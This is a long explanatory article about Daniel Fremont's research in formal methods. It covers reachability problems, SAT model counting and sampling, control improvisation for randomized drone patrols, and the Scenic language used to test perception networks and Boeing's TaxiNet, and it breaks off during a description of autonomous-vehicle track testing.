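# Daniel Fremont: from a Berkeley thesis in formal methods to a research group at UC Santa Cruz

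## How did Daniel Fremont come to formal methods?

Daniel J. Fremont is an associate professor of computer science and engineering at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He works in formal methods, the branch of computer science that applies mathematical techniques to the design and analysis of computer systems. On his home page, he divides the field into four tasks: specifying systems, verifying them by proving their properties, synthesizing them, and testing them in a principled way where full verification is out of reach.

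The traffic lights at a crossing of two roads can illustrate all four. A small program, the controller, switches each road's light between red and green. A specification is a precise, machine-readable statement of what the controller must do. Its first rule is that the two lights are never green together. A controller that leaves both lights red forever obeys that rule, so the specification also needs a rule that each light must turn green again and again.

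In verification, an algorithm checks a finished controller against the two rules. It works through the situations the controller can get into and produces either a proof that the rules hold or a counterexample, a run that breaks one of them. Suppose the designer has added a button that lets an ambulance driver turn the north–south light green at once. Pressing it while the east–west light is green makes both lights green, and that run is a counterexample. In synthesis, the designer supplies only the rules, and an algorithm constructs a controller that is certain to obey them. In testing, engineers run the controller on chosen sequences of events and watch for violations. This can expose faults, but it cannot rule out faults that appear only in sequences nobody tried. Engineers still rely on testing because proofs rarely scale to systems of realistic size. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic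 Improvisation* (2019), Fremont noted that some cars in 2016 ran 150 million lines of software, up from 10 million in 2010.

### From Newton fractals to a conference in Bordeaux

Fremont has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics from MIT, according to his biography at UC Santa Cruz. In the acknowledgments of his thesis, he writes that Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book on logic and self-reference, introduced him to mathematical logic and is still his favorite book. He also describes a class on logic and set theory, taught at MIT by the mathematician Henry Cohn, as "the greatest class I have ever attended". Cohn supervised him in a research project as well.

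The project began with Newton fractals. Newton's method finds a solution of an equation by repeatedly improving a first guess. If one colors every possible first guess by the solution it leads to, the borders between the colors are fractals. Fremont and Cohn were interested in the computability of these fractals, meaning what an algorithm can work out about them. The project then moved to reachability problems, which are about whether a system can get from one given state to another by permitted steps. It took Fremont to his first academic conference, a 2012 meeting on reachability problems in Bordeaux, where he discovered formal methods. The two subjects are closely related. For example, checking whether the two traffic lights can ever be green together is a reachability problem, because it means checking whether the controller can get into a state with both lights green.

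### Reachability on the integers

The paper is dated 15 December 2012 and lists the address of MIT's mathematics department. In it, Fremont (*The Reachability Problem for Affine Functions on the Integers*, 2012) considered affine functions, which multiply a number by one constant and add another: f(z) = az + b. Given a finite set of such functions with integer constants, Fremont asked whether one can get from a starting integer to a target by applying the functions in some order, each any number of times.

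With two or more coordinates instead of a single number, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers every case correctly. Fremont traced this to work by Michael Paterson on 3 × 3 matrices. Such results rely on storing a word in an integer, with each letter as a digit. Adding a letter then means multiplying by the base and adding a digit, which is an affine step. Two coordinates can hold two growing words. Deciding whether pairs from a given set can be appended to make the two words match is the Post correspondence problem, which is undecidable. The same construction does not fit in a single integer, and Fremont proved that an algorithm does exist in one dimension.

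The easy case is when every function multiplies its input by at least 2 or at most −2. For example, with f(z) = 2z + 1 and g(z) = 3z, we can ask whether 10 is reachable from 1. Both functions increase the absolute value of any number beyond 2 in absolute value, so a path that leaves the interval [−10, 10] can never return to 10, and the search can stay inside that interval. From 1 both functions lead to 3, from 3 they lead to 7 and 9, and from 7 and 9 every step goes past 10, so 10 is not reachable. The search always ends, but it can take exponential time because the length of the interval grows with the size of the numbers, which is exponential in their number of digits.

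This argument fails if one of the functions is a pure shift, meaning that it only adds or subtracts a constant. If h(z) = z − 5 is added to the other two functions, 10 can be reached by the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15, 10, but only by going through 15, which is outside the interval. Fremont solved this by postponing the shifts. Subtracting 5 and then tripling gives the same result as tripling first and then subtracting 5 three times, so all the subtractions can wait until the end. The algorithm then has to check whether the other functions reach a number at or above the target that leaves the same remainder on division by 5, as 15 does for 10. (A function with a negative multiplier makes this easier, since it can turn a downward shift into an upward one.) To do this, the algorithm builds a graph of the remainders and writes all its paths as a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of sequences.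 The graph can be exponentially large in the length of the input, and the expression exponentially larger than the graph, so the bound on the running time is doubly exponential.

Fremont proved the problem NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so a fast algorithm is unlikely. His proof needed only functions that add a constant. If the functions add 6, 10 and 15, for example, reaching a target from 0 means writing the target as a sum of sixes, tens and fifteens, and the general version of this puzzle is known to be hard. A wide gap remained between this lower bound and the upper bound. He also left open what happens when polynomials replace affine functions, and when fractions replace integers.

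Part of the gap has since closed. In *On Affine Reachability Problems* (2019), Jaax and Kiefer showed that the version with control states, in which a finite set of states determines which function may come next, is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They also cite a result by Finkel and colleagues that places Fremont's version, which has no control states, in PSPACE, so his doubly exponential bound is no longer the best known. When they wrote, no one knew whether any algorithm exists for fractions.

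### A doctorate in logic, under a computer scientist

Fremont's biography gives no years for his degrees, but he was still using an MIT address in December 2012 and was publishing from Berkeley by 2014. There he enrolled in the Group in Logic and the Methodology of Science, an interdisciplinary doctoral program, rather than in the computer science department. According to UC Berkeley's *Logic and the Methodology of Science*, the program's students learn mathematical logic and then either contribute to the theory or apply it in another field.

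Sanjit Seshia, a formal methods specialist from outside the Group, became Fremont's advisor even though Fremont, by his own account, had little to show beyond a vague interest in the subject. Seshia suggested topics and let him choose among them. Seshia also chaired the thesis committee, whose other members were the logician Antonio Montalbán, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the theoretical computer scientist Alistair Sinclair and the security researcher David Wagner. Fremont submitted the thesis in summer 2019. It is about algorithmic improvisation, the synthesis of systems that behave randomly but keep provable guarantees. Its methods draw on two operations he had been studying for years, counting the solutions of a logical formula and picking one of them at random.

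### Counting solutions and sampling them

In the formula "x or y", x and y can each be true or false. Three of the four combinations make the formula true, and these are its solutions. A SAT solver, the standard tool for such formulas, finds one solution to a formula or reports that there are none. Model counting means finding the number of solutions, here 3. Uniform sampling means picking a solution at random, with each equally likely, so here each has probability one third.

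Even in this tiny case, a careless method fails. One such method flips a coin for x. If x is true, it flips again for y, and if x is false, y has to be true. The solution with x false then turns up half the time instead of a third. To make all three solutions equally likely, the first flip has to make x true with probability 2/3, because x is true in two of them. Anyone who can count the solutions can therefore sample them evenly. But a formula with a thousand variables has 2^1,000 combinations, and exact counting is generally infeasible, so researchers look for approximate methods with a proven margin of error.

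Supratik Chakraborty of IIT Bombay, with Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi of Rice University, had published such methods in 2013. The methods add random parity constraints to the formula, such as requiring that an even number of some randomly chosen variables be true. Each constraint splits the solutions roughly in half, so a handful of constraints divides them into many "cells" of roughly equal size. The methods then pick a cell at random and list every solution in it. Drawing one solution from the list gives a nearly uniform sample, and multiplying the length of the list by the number of cells estimates the total number of solutions.

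Fremont and Seshia joined the three for the next steps. *Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT* (2014) extended the method to solutions with unequal weights. If the three solutions of "x or y" weigh 1, ½ and ½, the total to compute is 2, and a sampler should return the heaviest solution half the time. Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees had to find the heaviest solution in a cell, which is itself a very hard problem. The new algorithm needs only a SAT solver and a way to look up the weight of a given solution. It estimates the total to within a factor the user chooses, with a probability the user also chooses. It handled problems with several thousand variables.

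The condition is that the "tilt", the ratio of the heaviest solution's weight to the lightest's, stays small. Chakraborty and colleagues argued that this is reasonable in probabilistic reasoning, where the numbers often come from human experts' rough estimates and no explanation of the evidence is overwhelmingly more likely than another. The condition doesn't hold in every application, and for large tilts they gave a variant that requires a more powerful kind of solver. According to Fremont's publication list at UC Santa Cruz, the five authors are in alphabetical order on this paper and the next, so the order doesn't show who did what.

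The second paper addressed a problem from chip design. A chip has too many possible inputs to try them all, so engineers write constraints that a sensible input satisfies and use a solver to produce random inputs that meet them. Since nobody knows beforehand which inputs will expose a fault, each should be equally likely. The best existing sampler, UniGen, took one solution from a cell before moving to a new one. In *On Parallel Scalable Uniform SAT Witness Generation*, Chakraborty, Fremont and colleagues (2015) presented UniGen2, which takes several solutions from the same cell, 11 in their experiments.

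Samples from one cell are no longer fully independent, and Chakraborty and colleagues had to prove that this does little harm. If one input in 10,000 triggers a fault, under their bounds a tester needs about 117,000 samples from UniGen, or 120,000 from UniGen2, for an even chance of finding it. But UniGen2 reduces the expected number of solver calls from 43.5 million to 3.4 million. On a single processor core, UniGen2 was on average 21 times slower than one plain call to the solver, while UniGen was 470 times slower. Industry wanted a factor of about 10, which the researchers expected to approach by running the sampler on two to four cores in parallel.

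The proven guarantee is loose, allowing a solution to come up as much as 17 times too often or too seldom at the setting the researchers used. In practice, the samples looked indistinguishable from a perfect sampler's, though the researchers could check this only on formulas with fewer than 100,000 solutions, few enough to list.

### Maximum model counting

With Seshia and Markus Rabe, then also at Berkeley, Fremont next put counting and sampling to work on a problem of their own. Fremont, Rabe and Seshia (2017), in *Maximum Model Counting*, asked how to set some of a formula's variables so that the rest have as many solutions as possible. In "x or y", setting x to true leaves two choices for y and setting it to false leaves one, so the maximum is 2. (The full definition also allows auxiliary variables, which must have some suitable value but do not add to the count.)

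Their main example is a password checker with a back door. It normally answers yes or no, but if the user types one secret 32-bit number, it prints the password. An input with more possible answers can leak more, so finding the worst leak means finding the input with the most answers. Trying inputs at random is impractical because only one in about four billion opens the back door. Fremont and his co-authors instead sampled uniformly from all pairs of an input and a possible answer. The secret number has about four billion possible answers and every other input has two, so the secret number appears in about a third of all pairs, and a few samples are usually enough to find it.

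If the back door leaked only 16 bits, each sample would still have less than a one in 65,000 chance of finding the bad input. Copying the formula improves the odds by pairing each input with two independent answers. This squares the counts, so the bad input has four billion answer pairs while every other input has four, and the chance rises to about one in five. More copies raise the counts to higher powers. Fremont and colleagues proved that, with enough copies, the method comes within any chosen factor of the true maximum, with any chosen probability short of certainty.

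For a 32-bit input and an answer correct to within a factor of 2, however, the theorem requires 64 copies, and the resulting formulas were generally too large for the samplers of the time, including the 2015 sampler that the method uses. Fremont and his coauthors therefore advised starting with no copies and adding them one at a time, which gives up the guaranteed upper bound but often finds a bad input early. Other researchers have since worked on the problem, including Vigouroux, Ene and colleagues (2022), who designed a different algorithm for it in *BAXMC*.

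## What did his Berkeley thesis on algorithmic improvisation show?

Synthesis usually produces a system that always reacts the same way to the same situation. In his thesis, Fremont argued that designers often don't want this. A program that tests a media player should feed it a variety of audio files. A robot exploring unknown terrain can move randomly to cover more ground without building a detailed map, which makes it more robust. A security robot should be unpredictable, since an intruder can plan around a fixed route. A controller that switches the lights on and off while a family is on holiday should be realistic, so it can't use the same times every day.

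Adding randomness to a finished system may break its guarantees. For example, a patrolling robot that wanders at random may run out of battery before it gets back to the charger. Engineers could make it head for the charger whenever the battery is low, but its route may then become predictable again. Fremont instead made randomness a requirement in the specification, so the synthesis algorithm has to satisfy it along with the other requirements.

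According to Fremont's thesis, Sanjit Seshia and the music researcher David Wessel conceived algorithmic improvisation in 2013. Alexandre Donzé and colleagues, including Seshia and Wessel, then introduced its core problem, control improvisation, as a way to generate variations on a melody that respect the conventions of a genre. Their heuristic algorithm did not guarantee that the soft constraint would be met, and it could not check whether the constraints were compatible. In a 2015 paper, Fremont, Donzé, Seshia and Wessel redefined the problem to suit a wider range of uses and gave the first algorithms with guarantees. The thesis uses the formulation from an extended version of that paper, *Control Improvisation* (2017), by Fremont, Donzé and Seshia.

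### Hard, soft and randomness constraints

An improviser generates finite sequences of symbols, which can stand for musical notes or a robot's moves. Let I be the set of all sequences that have a permitted length and satisfy the hard constraint. Let A be the subset of I that also has some further, desirable property. The improviser must meet three requirements:

- Hard constraint: every sequence it generates is in I.
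- Soft constraint: the sequence is in A with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Randomness constraint: each sequence in I has a probability between λ and ρ.

Fremont proved that an improviser exists exactly when the numbers of sequences in the two sets, |I| and |A|, satisfy these inequalities:

- 1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ
- |A| ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ
- |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ

If λ is 0, the limits that involve it disappear.

Suppose a security robot has ten permitted routes, four of which are short, so |I| = 10 and |A| = 4. It should take a short route at least 75% of the time (ε = 0.25), and no route may have a probability above 0.2 (ρ = 0.2). There is no minimum probability (λ = 0). Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the robot needs at least 1/0.2 = 5 routes, and it has ten. To reach a combined probability of 0.75, it needs at least 0.75/0.2 = 3.75 short routes, so four are enough. One solution gives each short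 route a probability of 0.1875 and shares the remaining 0.25 among the six long ones.

If the designer lowers ρ to 0.15, no solution exists, because the robot would need 0.75/0.15 = 5 short routes and it has only four. Four short routes at 0.15 each add up to 0.6, so the designer can keep the lower cap by settling for a short route only 60% of the time.

The limits involving λ rule out the opposite problem, where rare sequences take up too much probability. If every route must have a probability of at least 0.05, the six long routes take up at least 0.3 in total, more than the 0.25 available to them. If the minimum were above 0.1, ten routes would have a total probability above 1.

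Fremont proved that the inequalities are sufficient by constructing an improviser. It first reserves the minimum probability λ for each sequence outside A, then gives the sequences in A as much of the rest as ρ allows. Any remaining probability goes to the sequences outside A. In the example with ρ = 0.2, each short route gets 0.2 and the six long ones share 0.2. No improviser with the same λ and ρ can satisfy the soft constraint more often. To generate a sequence, this improviser flips a biased coin to choose between A and the rest of I, then picks uniformly from the chosen set. Building it therefore requires only counting and uniform sampling, the two operations Fremont had already worked on for logical formulas.

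### Which specifications are tractable

The difficulty of counting depends on how the designer writes the constraints. The easiest case is the deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. For example, a rule that a drone must recharge after at most three visits needs five states. Four record the number of visits since the last charge, from zero to three, and the fifth records that the drone has broken the rule.

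In such an automaton, each symbol leads from a state to exactly one next state. The number of ways to complete a sequence from a state is therefore the sum of the numbers for the states that can come next. An algorithm can fill in a table of these numbers, working backward from the end of the sequence, and use it to count and sample sequences. If automata express both the hard and the soft constraint, the time to build an improviser grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

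Nondeterministic automata can be more compact than deterministic ones because one symbol may lead to several states. But a single sequence can then follow many paths, and an algorithm that counts paths will count it many times. Fremont and his coauthors proved that control improvisation with these automata is #P-equivalent, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The same is true for general context-free grammars, which are sets of rules often used to define file formats. If the grammar allows only one way to parse each sequence, there is an efficient algorithm when the other constraint is a deterministic automaton. If both constraints are such grammars, the problem is again #P-equivalent.

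The problem is also #P-equivalent for logical formulas, but here an approximate method is available. Running the exact construction with approximate counts can go badly wrong. Suppose A has a million sequences, I has one more, and the constraints require them all to be about equally likely. If the algorithm underestimates the size of A by 10%, it calculates that A can hold only 90% of the probability and gives the remaining 10% to the one other sequence, which should come up about once in a million times. Fremont and colleagues avoided counting altogether. Their improviser samples almost evenly from A with probability 1 − ε and from all of I otherwise. It satisfies the hard and soft constraints and exceeds the cap ρ by at most a factor of slightly more than 1 + ε.

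Handling several soft constraints at once is harder still. The problem becomes #P-hard even with deterministic automata, and the general method needs a separate count for every combination of satisfied and violated constraints. With 24 constraints, there are about 17 million combinations.

### Planning against an opponent

In *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018), Fremont and Seshia extended the problem to systems that must respond to their surroundings as they run, instead of generating the whole sequence in advance. They modeled this as a game in which the improviser and an opponent take turns adding a symbol to a sequence. The hard, soft and randomness constraints apply to the combined sequence and must hold whatever the opponent does. They dropped the minimum probability λ, because an opponent can always give some sequences zero probability by never making a certain move.

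The number of permitted sequences no longer determines whether a solution exists, because the opponent may be able to block most of them. Fremont and Seshia replaced it with the "width" of the game, the number of permitted sequences that the improviser can keep possible against any opponent. A solution exists exactly when the width of I is at least 1/ρ and the width of A is at least (1 − ε)/ρ.

The thesis illustrates this with a counter that starts at 0. The improviser moves first, and the players make four moves in all, each raising the counter by 1, lowering it by 1 or leaving it alone. The counter must stay between −2 and 2. Of the 81 possible sequences, 69 obey this rule, but the width is only 4. One can see this by working backward:

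- Before the opponent's last move, a counter at 2 or −2 has width 0, because the opponent can push it out of range. At −1, 0 or 1 the width is 1.
- Before the improviser's second move, the widths of the next positions add up, because the improviser can choose among them at random. This gives 3 at 0, 2 at 1 or −1, and 1 at 2 or −2.
- Before the opponent's first move, only the smallest of the next widths counts. This gives 2 at 0, and 1 at 1 or −1.
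- At the start, the improviser adds these up again and gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

An improviser can use the widths as weights when choosing moves, but it may also need memory. Fremont showed this with a small abstract game, which can be pictured as a robot choosing between a corridor and a hall. In the corridor, the opponent either lets the robot finish by a short route or sends it to the hall. From the hall, the robot can take a short exit or a long one. No route may have a probability above 1/3, and the robot must take a short route at least 2/3 of the time.

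If the opponent always lets the robot finish from the corridor, only three routes are possible, so each must have a probability of exactly 1/3. The robot must therefore enter the corridor a third of the time, and when it goes straight to the hall, it must choose evenly between the exits. But if the opponent sends it from the corridor to the hall, the robot must always take the short exit, because an even choice would make the route short only half the time. The robot therefore has to remember how it reached the hall. Without a randomness constraint, games where a player only has to reach or avoid certain states never require memory.

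The reactive problem still has a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic automata. It is PSPACE-hard for nondeterministic automata and for temporal logic, a common language for specifying how a system behaves over time. Finding a single winning strategy is already PSPACE-hard in these cases, so by this coarse measure, requiring randomness adds no difficulty.

### Patrolling drones

Fremont tested the methods on patrolling drones. In the first experiment, the drone had to visit five locations, never the same one twice in a row, and end at its home base, where it also had to recharge after at most three visits. At least 80% of the time, it had to visit each location exactly once. On his project page, Fremont reports that no route had a probability above about 1/2,000. The improviser chose only the order of the visits, and other software planned the flights between them. With Ankush Desai,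 Brent Schlotfeldt, Yasser Shoukry and Dinesh Thakur, he ran the system on a real drone, which completed its patrols without hitting obstacles.

The second experiment added another drone that the improviser did not control. The patrolling drone had to visit four locations on a 7 × 7 grid without a collision, and at least 75% of the time it had to visit each exactly once. The task is impossible if the other drone can sit on one of the locations, so that drone is assumed never to enter them or a square in the middle. In simulations, the other drone either flew in a fixed loop or chased the patrolling drone. The patrolling drone completed its task every time, and it took different routes even when the other drone repeated itself.

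Fremont measured these running times on unoptimized Python code, using a MacBook Pro for the first experiment:

| Setting | Size of problem | Time to build improviser | Time to generate a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | 5 locations, up to 12 steps | 0.38 s | 0.026 ms |
| One drone | 11 locations, up to 24 steps | 220 s | 0.095 ms |
| One drone | 7 locations, up to 300 steps | 110 s | 0.44 ms |
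| Two drones | 7 × 7 grid, 60 moves | 44 s | 0.96 ms |
| Two drones | 13 × 13 grid, 60 moves | 630 s | 0.88 ms |

The time to build an improviser grows only in proportion to the length of the route, but each additional location doubles the number of states in the automaton, which has to remember which locations the drone has visited. A second drone multiplies the states again because the automaton must track both positions. On the 13 × 13 grid, the automaton for two drones has over 900,000 states. Fremont wrote that building explicit automata for many robots would be "totally impractical". He suggested that logical formulas might avoid the problem, but he had not tested whether counting algorithms could handle formulas of that size.

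The guarantees also depend on the model. If the other drone entered one of the forbidden squares, the run would satisfy the specification even if the two drones then collided.

### Imitating a household

Nobody can write a formal specification for some tasks, such as making the lighting controller behave like the people who live in the house. In *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (2015), Ilge Akkaya, Fremont and colleagues therefore learned a model from data. They used 100 days of power readings from three lights in a British house to estimate when the lights go on and off and how long they stay on or off.

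They also wanted to limit power use in each hour. A model checker, a program that automatically verifies properties of a model, calculated how often the learned model would stay within each limit. The researchers then adjusted the model. During peak hours, they cut off unusually long periods with a light on and made the kitchen and living room lights, which used the most power, less likely to go on. For most hours, the adjusted model was more likely to stay within the limit than the real household had been, and its daily patterns still looked similar.

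This procedure is heuristic and does not enforce the randomness constraint. Its adjustments could in principle remove enough randomness to make the lights predictable, although this did not happen in the experiments. For designers who can describe the distribution they want, the thesis offers a variant of improvisation that uses the programming language Scenic.

### Entropy, cost and diversity

The thesis listed several ways to generalize the constraints, and Fremont later worked on some of them. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021), which Fremont and Seshia coauthored, replaced the cap on each sequence's probability with a requirement on causal entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty, so a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy and a coin that always lands heads has none. Causal entropy measures the uncertainty of each of the controller's choices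 in turn, given what has happened so far. The framework can also combine an opponent with chance events, so that a drone could face both a hostile drone and random gusts of wind. The researchers argued from theory and experiments that the problem remains tractable.

Another gap in the original randomness constraint was that it allowed part of a string to be predictable as long as the whole string was hard to guess. Suppose an improviser generates strings of 100 bits and no string may have a probability above 1 in 2^50. It can satisfy this by making the first 50 bits always zero and choosing the others at random.

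*Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) gives an example in which even a uniform distribution fails. A robot can patrol through a large room, with a million possible paths, or a small one, with a thousand. If every path is equally likely, the robot enters the large room 99.9% of the time, so an intruder only needs to avoid that room. The paper's solution is to give each path a label, such as the room it goes through, and to set limits on the probability of each label, with separate limits for the paths within a label.

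Gittis and colleagues also changed the soft constraint to a limit on the average cost. The earlier kind of constraint, such as a rule that a route should usually take at most five minutes, treats a six-minute route and a week-long one as equally bad.

To check whether a solution exists, they find the distribution with the lowest average time that satisfies the randomness constraints. In a toy example from the paper, four routes through the large room take 1, 2, 4 and 7 minutes, and three through the small room take 3, 5 and 6 minutes. The robot must use each room at least 20% of the time, and within a room each route must have a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. In the large room, every route first gets 0.1, and the remaining probability goes to the quickest routes until they reach the cap. This gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average of 2.2 minutes. The same method gives an average of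 4.1 minutes in the small room. The robot should therefore use the small room only 20% of the time, for an overall average of 2.58 minutes. If the designer demands a lower average, no solution exists.

As in the thesis, this is efficient when deterministic automata express the specification. But if costs add up along a route, the running time also grows with their size. For specifications written as logical formulas, Gittis and colleagues gave an approximate algorithm that relies on the formula sampling and counting methods Fremont had helped develop as a student.

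The limits on paths within each label stop a robot from satisfying the label constraint by always using the same path through each room, but good limits can be difficult to choose. Gittis and colleagues therefore offered a version that drops these limits and looks for the distribution with the highest entropy, to within a margin the designer chooses. Like the thesis, their work considered only sequences of bounded length. Patrols are more naturally modeled as endless, but it is not clear what the randomness constraint should then require. With infinitely many possible routes, each one can have a probability of zero, so a cap on their probabilities rules nothing out.

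## How was Scenic built and tested, and with whom?

The improvisers in Fremont's thesis cap the probability of each sequence so that none becomes predictable. This suits a patrol route, but it isn't enough for the traffic scenes used to test a self-driving car. If a program places 12 cars at random, with all positions and directions equally likely, some will face sideways and others will overlap. Real cars keep to lanes, leave typical gaps and come in some colors more often than others. An engineer may also want a particular kind of scene, such as a traffic jam.

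Fremont's solution was to let the engineer write the distribution as a program. Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, which means its programs make random choices and so define how likely each result is. Each run produces a scene, which is a list of objects with their positions, headings and other properties. A simulator then turns the scene into images or motion. In *Scenic* (2019), Fremont, Yue and colleagues generated bumper-to-bumper traffic with a program of about 20 lines.

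Fremont developed Scenic at Berkeley with Tommaso Dreossi, Shromona Ghosh, Xiangyu Yue, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia. The 2019 paper lists Fremont first and credits Yue, Dreossi and Ghosh with equal contributions. Dreossi and Seshia had already proposed testing perception systems by varying meaningful features of a scene, such as the positions of the cars, instead of individual pixels. In 2018, all five coauthors had also worked on adding a network's failures to its training data, and Scenic made both the testing and the retraining easier.

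### A badly parked car, line by line

One example in Fremont's thesis is a car parked at an angle to the curb. The program first loads a library with a map and some car models. The line `ego = Car` then creates the car that carries the camera. The line doesn't include a position, so Scenic uses the library's default and places the car at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic.

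The next line, `spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb`, picks a random point on the part of the curb visible to the camera. The library also stores the direction of traffic along the curb, so the point has a heading as well as a position.

Then `badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * (10, 20) deg` picks 1 or −1 with equal probability and multiplies it by a random number between 10 and 20, giving an angle of 10° to 20° to one side or the other.

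The last statement creates the parked car. `Car left of spot by 0.5` puts the car half a meter from the curb, on the road side, and `facing badAngle relative to roadDirection` turns it away from the direction of the road. Without `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north.

The half meter is the gap to the side of the car, so the position of the car's center depends on the car's width, which depends on the model, which is also random. Scenic determines this order automatically, choosing the model first and the position last. If the engineer adds `with model BUS`, the center moves farther from the curb without any other change to the program.

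The program has no rule against collisions because Scenic by default requires objects to lie inside the workspace, not overlap and be visible to the camera. Engineers can add other requirements. To get an oncoming car, for example, they can place a second car 20 to 40 meters ahead and require the camera car to be within the second car's narrow field of view, without working out which roads have oncoming traffic. Requirements can also be soft, as in control improvisation, which means Scenic enforces them only with a probability the engineer chooses.

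### Rejecting and pruning

To generate a scene, Scenic runs the program, checks the requirements and starts again if any fails. This method, called rejection sampling, produces exactly the distribution the program defines, restricted to valid scenes. It can be slow, and it never ends if the requirements contradict each other. In the 2019 experiments, all reasonable programs needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. But a program that puts 30 cars into a congested intersection amounts to a packing problem, and even simple packing problems are NP-hard.

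Before sampling, Scenic prunes positions that would always fail, which reduces the number of attempts. If a car 2 meters wide has to fit on a road 6 meters wide, its center can't be within a meter of either edge, so Scenic can remove a third of the positions. A second technique uses direction: if the scene needs an oncoming car at most 40 meters away, Scenic drops every stretch of road that has no suitable lane within that distance. A third uses width: if the scene needs three lanes of traffic, which won't fit on a narrow road, Scenic keeps only the parts of that road close enough to another road for some of the cars to be there instead.

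The removed positions could never have led to a valid scene, so pruning doesn't change the distribution. In some cases it cut the number of samples by a factor of 3 or more. Pruning works because Scenic is more restricted than general probabilistic languages. A program can't use a random value to decide which instructions to run next, so Scenic can determine in advance which region each position comes from.

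### Finding cars in a video game

In the 2019 paper, Fremont and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in images and draws a box around each. They rendered the scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They had to reconstruct the roads from a picture of the game's map, and because the result was imperfect, they manually removed images with cars on sidewalks.

They first trained the network on 4,000 images from general Scenic programs with one to four cars. Its precision, the share of its boxes that matched a car, was 83.1% on similar images, 85.7% on sunny scenes at noon and 72.8% on rainy scenes at midnight. Recall, the share of cars it found, stayed between 92% and 95%, so the network still found most of the cars in rainy midnight scenes but drew more wrong boxes.

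The second experiment used images that other researchers had collected by letting the game's own AI drive around. A network trained on 5,000 of them had a precision of 72.9% on ordinary images but only 62.8% when one car partly hid another. Replacing 250 of the training images with Scenic images of overlapping cars raised precision on overlapping cars to 68.9% and left precision on ordinary images almost unchanged. This result alone is weak, because the gain was about as large as the variation between training runs. A similar experiment using only Scenic images gave a clearer result. When overlapping cars made up a fifth of the training set, recall on such scenes rose from 82.1% to 89.7%, with a variation of only about 1.4 points.

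The third experiment began with a single mistake, in which the network took one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, for three. The researchers wrote variants of the scene that changed some features and kept the rest. Precision was only 50.5% with a different background but 80.3% with different car models and colors, so the problem had more to do with the car than the background. Further variants pointed to the viewing angle and how close the car was. The team then replaced a tenth of the original training set with images of close cars, which raised precision on general scenes from 82.9% to 87.4% and lowered recall by about a percentage point. Cropping, flipping and blurring the misclassified image, a standard way to produce more training data, reduced precision to 78.7%.

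All the test images came from the game, so these figures don't show how well the retrained networks would do on real streets.

### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

Seshia, Fremont, Dreossi, Ghosh, Edward Kim and two other colleagues built Scenic into VerifAI, a toolkit they published in 2019. VerifAI picks a scene, simulates the system in it, checks the result against a specification and uses the outcome to choose further scenes. It scores each run. If an aircraft must stay within 1.5 meters of a line, a run whose largest deviation is 1 meter scores 0.5, and one whose largest deviation is 4 meters scores −2.5. A search algorithm can look for scenes with low scores.

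The toolkit's first full industrial trial was on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera on the right wing, and a handwritten controller steers. Dragos Margineantu and Denis Osipychev of Boeing worked on the study with Fremont, Seshia and Johnathan Chiu of Berkeley. Boeing supplied the system and the 1.5-meter requirement but at first didn't tell the Berkeley team which images it had trained the network on, so the team couldn't guess the weak spots in advance.

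*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), by Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, describes a Scenic program that varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and angle. The aircraft could start up to 8 meters off the centerline. It had to get within 1.5 meters of it in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second simulation. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft succeeded 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

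The failures had several causes. The system did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off where another runway crossed and hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failed cases with the true position instead of the network's estimate. Every run then met the requirement, which showed that the fault lay in the network and not in the controller.

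They retrained the network three times, each time with the same number of images as Boeing had used:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

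The last network still usually strayed by several meters at the crossing, and it did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. Adding crossing images to the second training set, instead of building a new one, reduced the success rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing didn't intend to deploy. The retraining images came from the Scenic program used for the test runs or a variant of it, so the improvement may not carry over to other conditions.

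### A hesitating pedestrian

The next study compared simulation with a real car. Vehicles had been tested on chosen scenarios before, and by 2026 this had become a key method for validating autonomous vehicles, according to *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026). In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked whether a formal model could pick out the scenarios worth trying on a track. Track tests are expensive, and this one took about eight people half a day to set up and another half day to do around 25 runs.

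The paper had three co-authors from the motoring organization AAA Northern California, Nevada & Utah and three from LG Electronics, who had helped develop the simulator. The simulator contained a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from Baidu.

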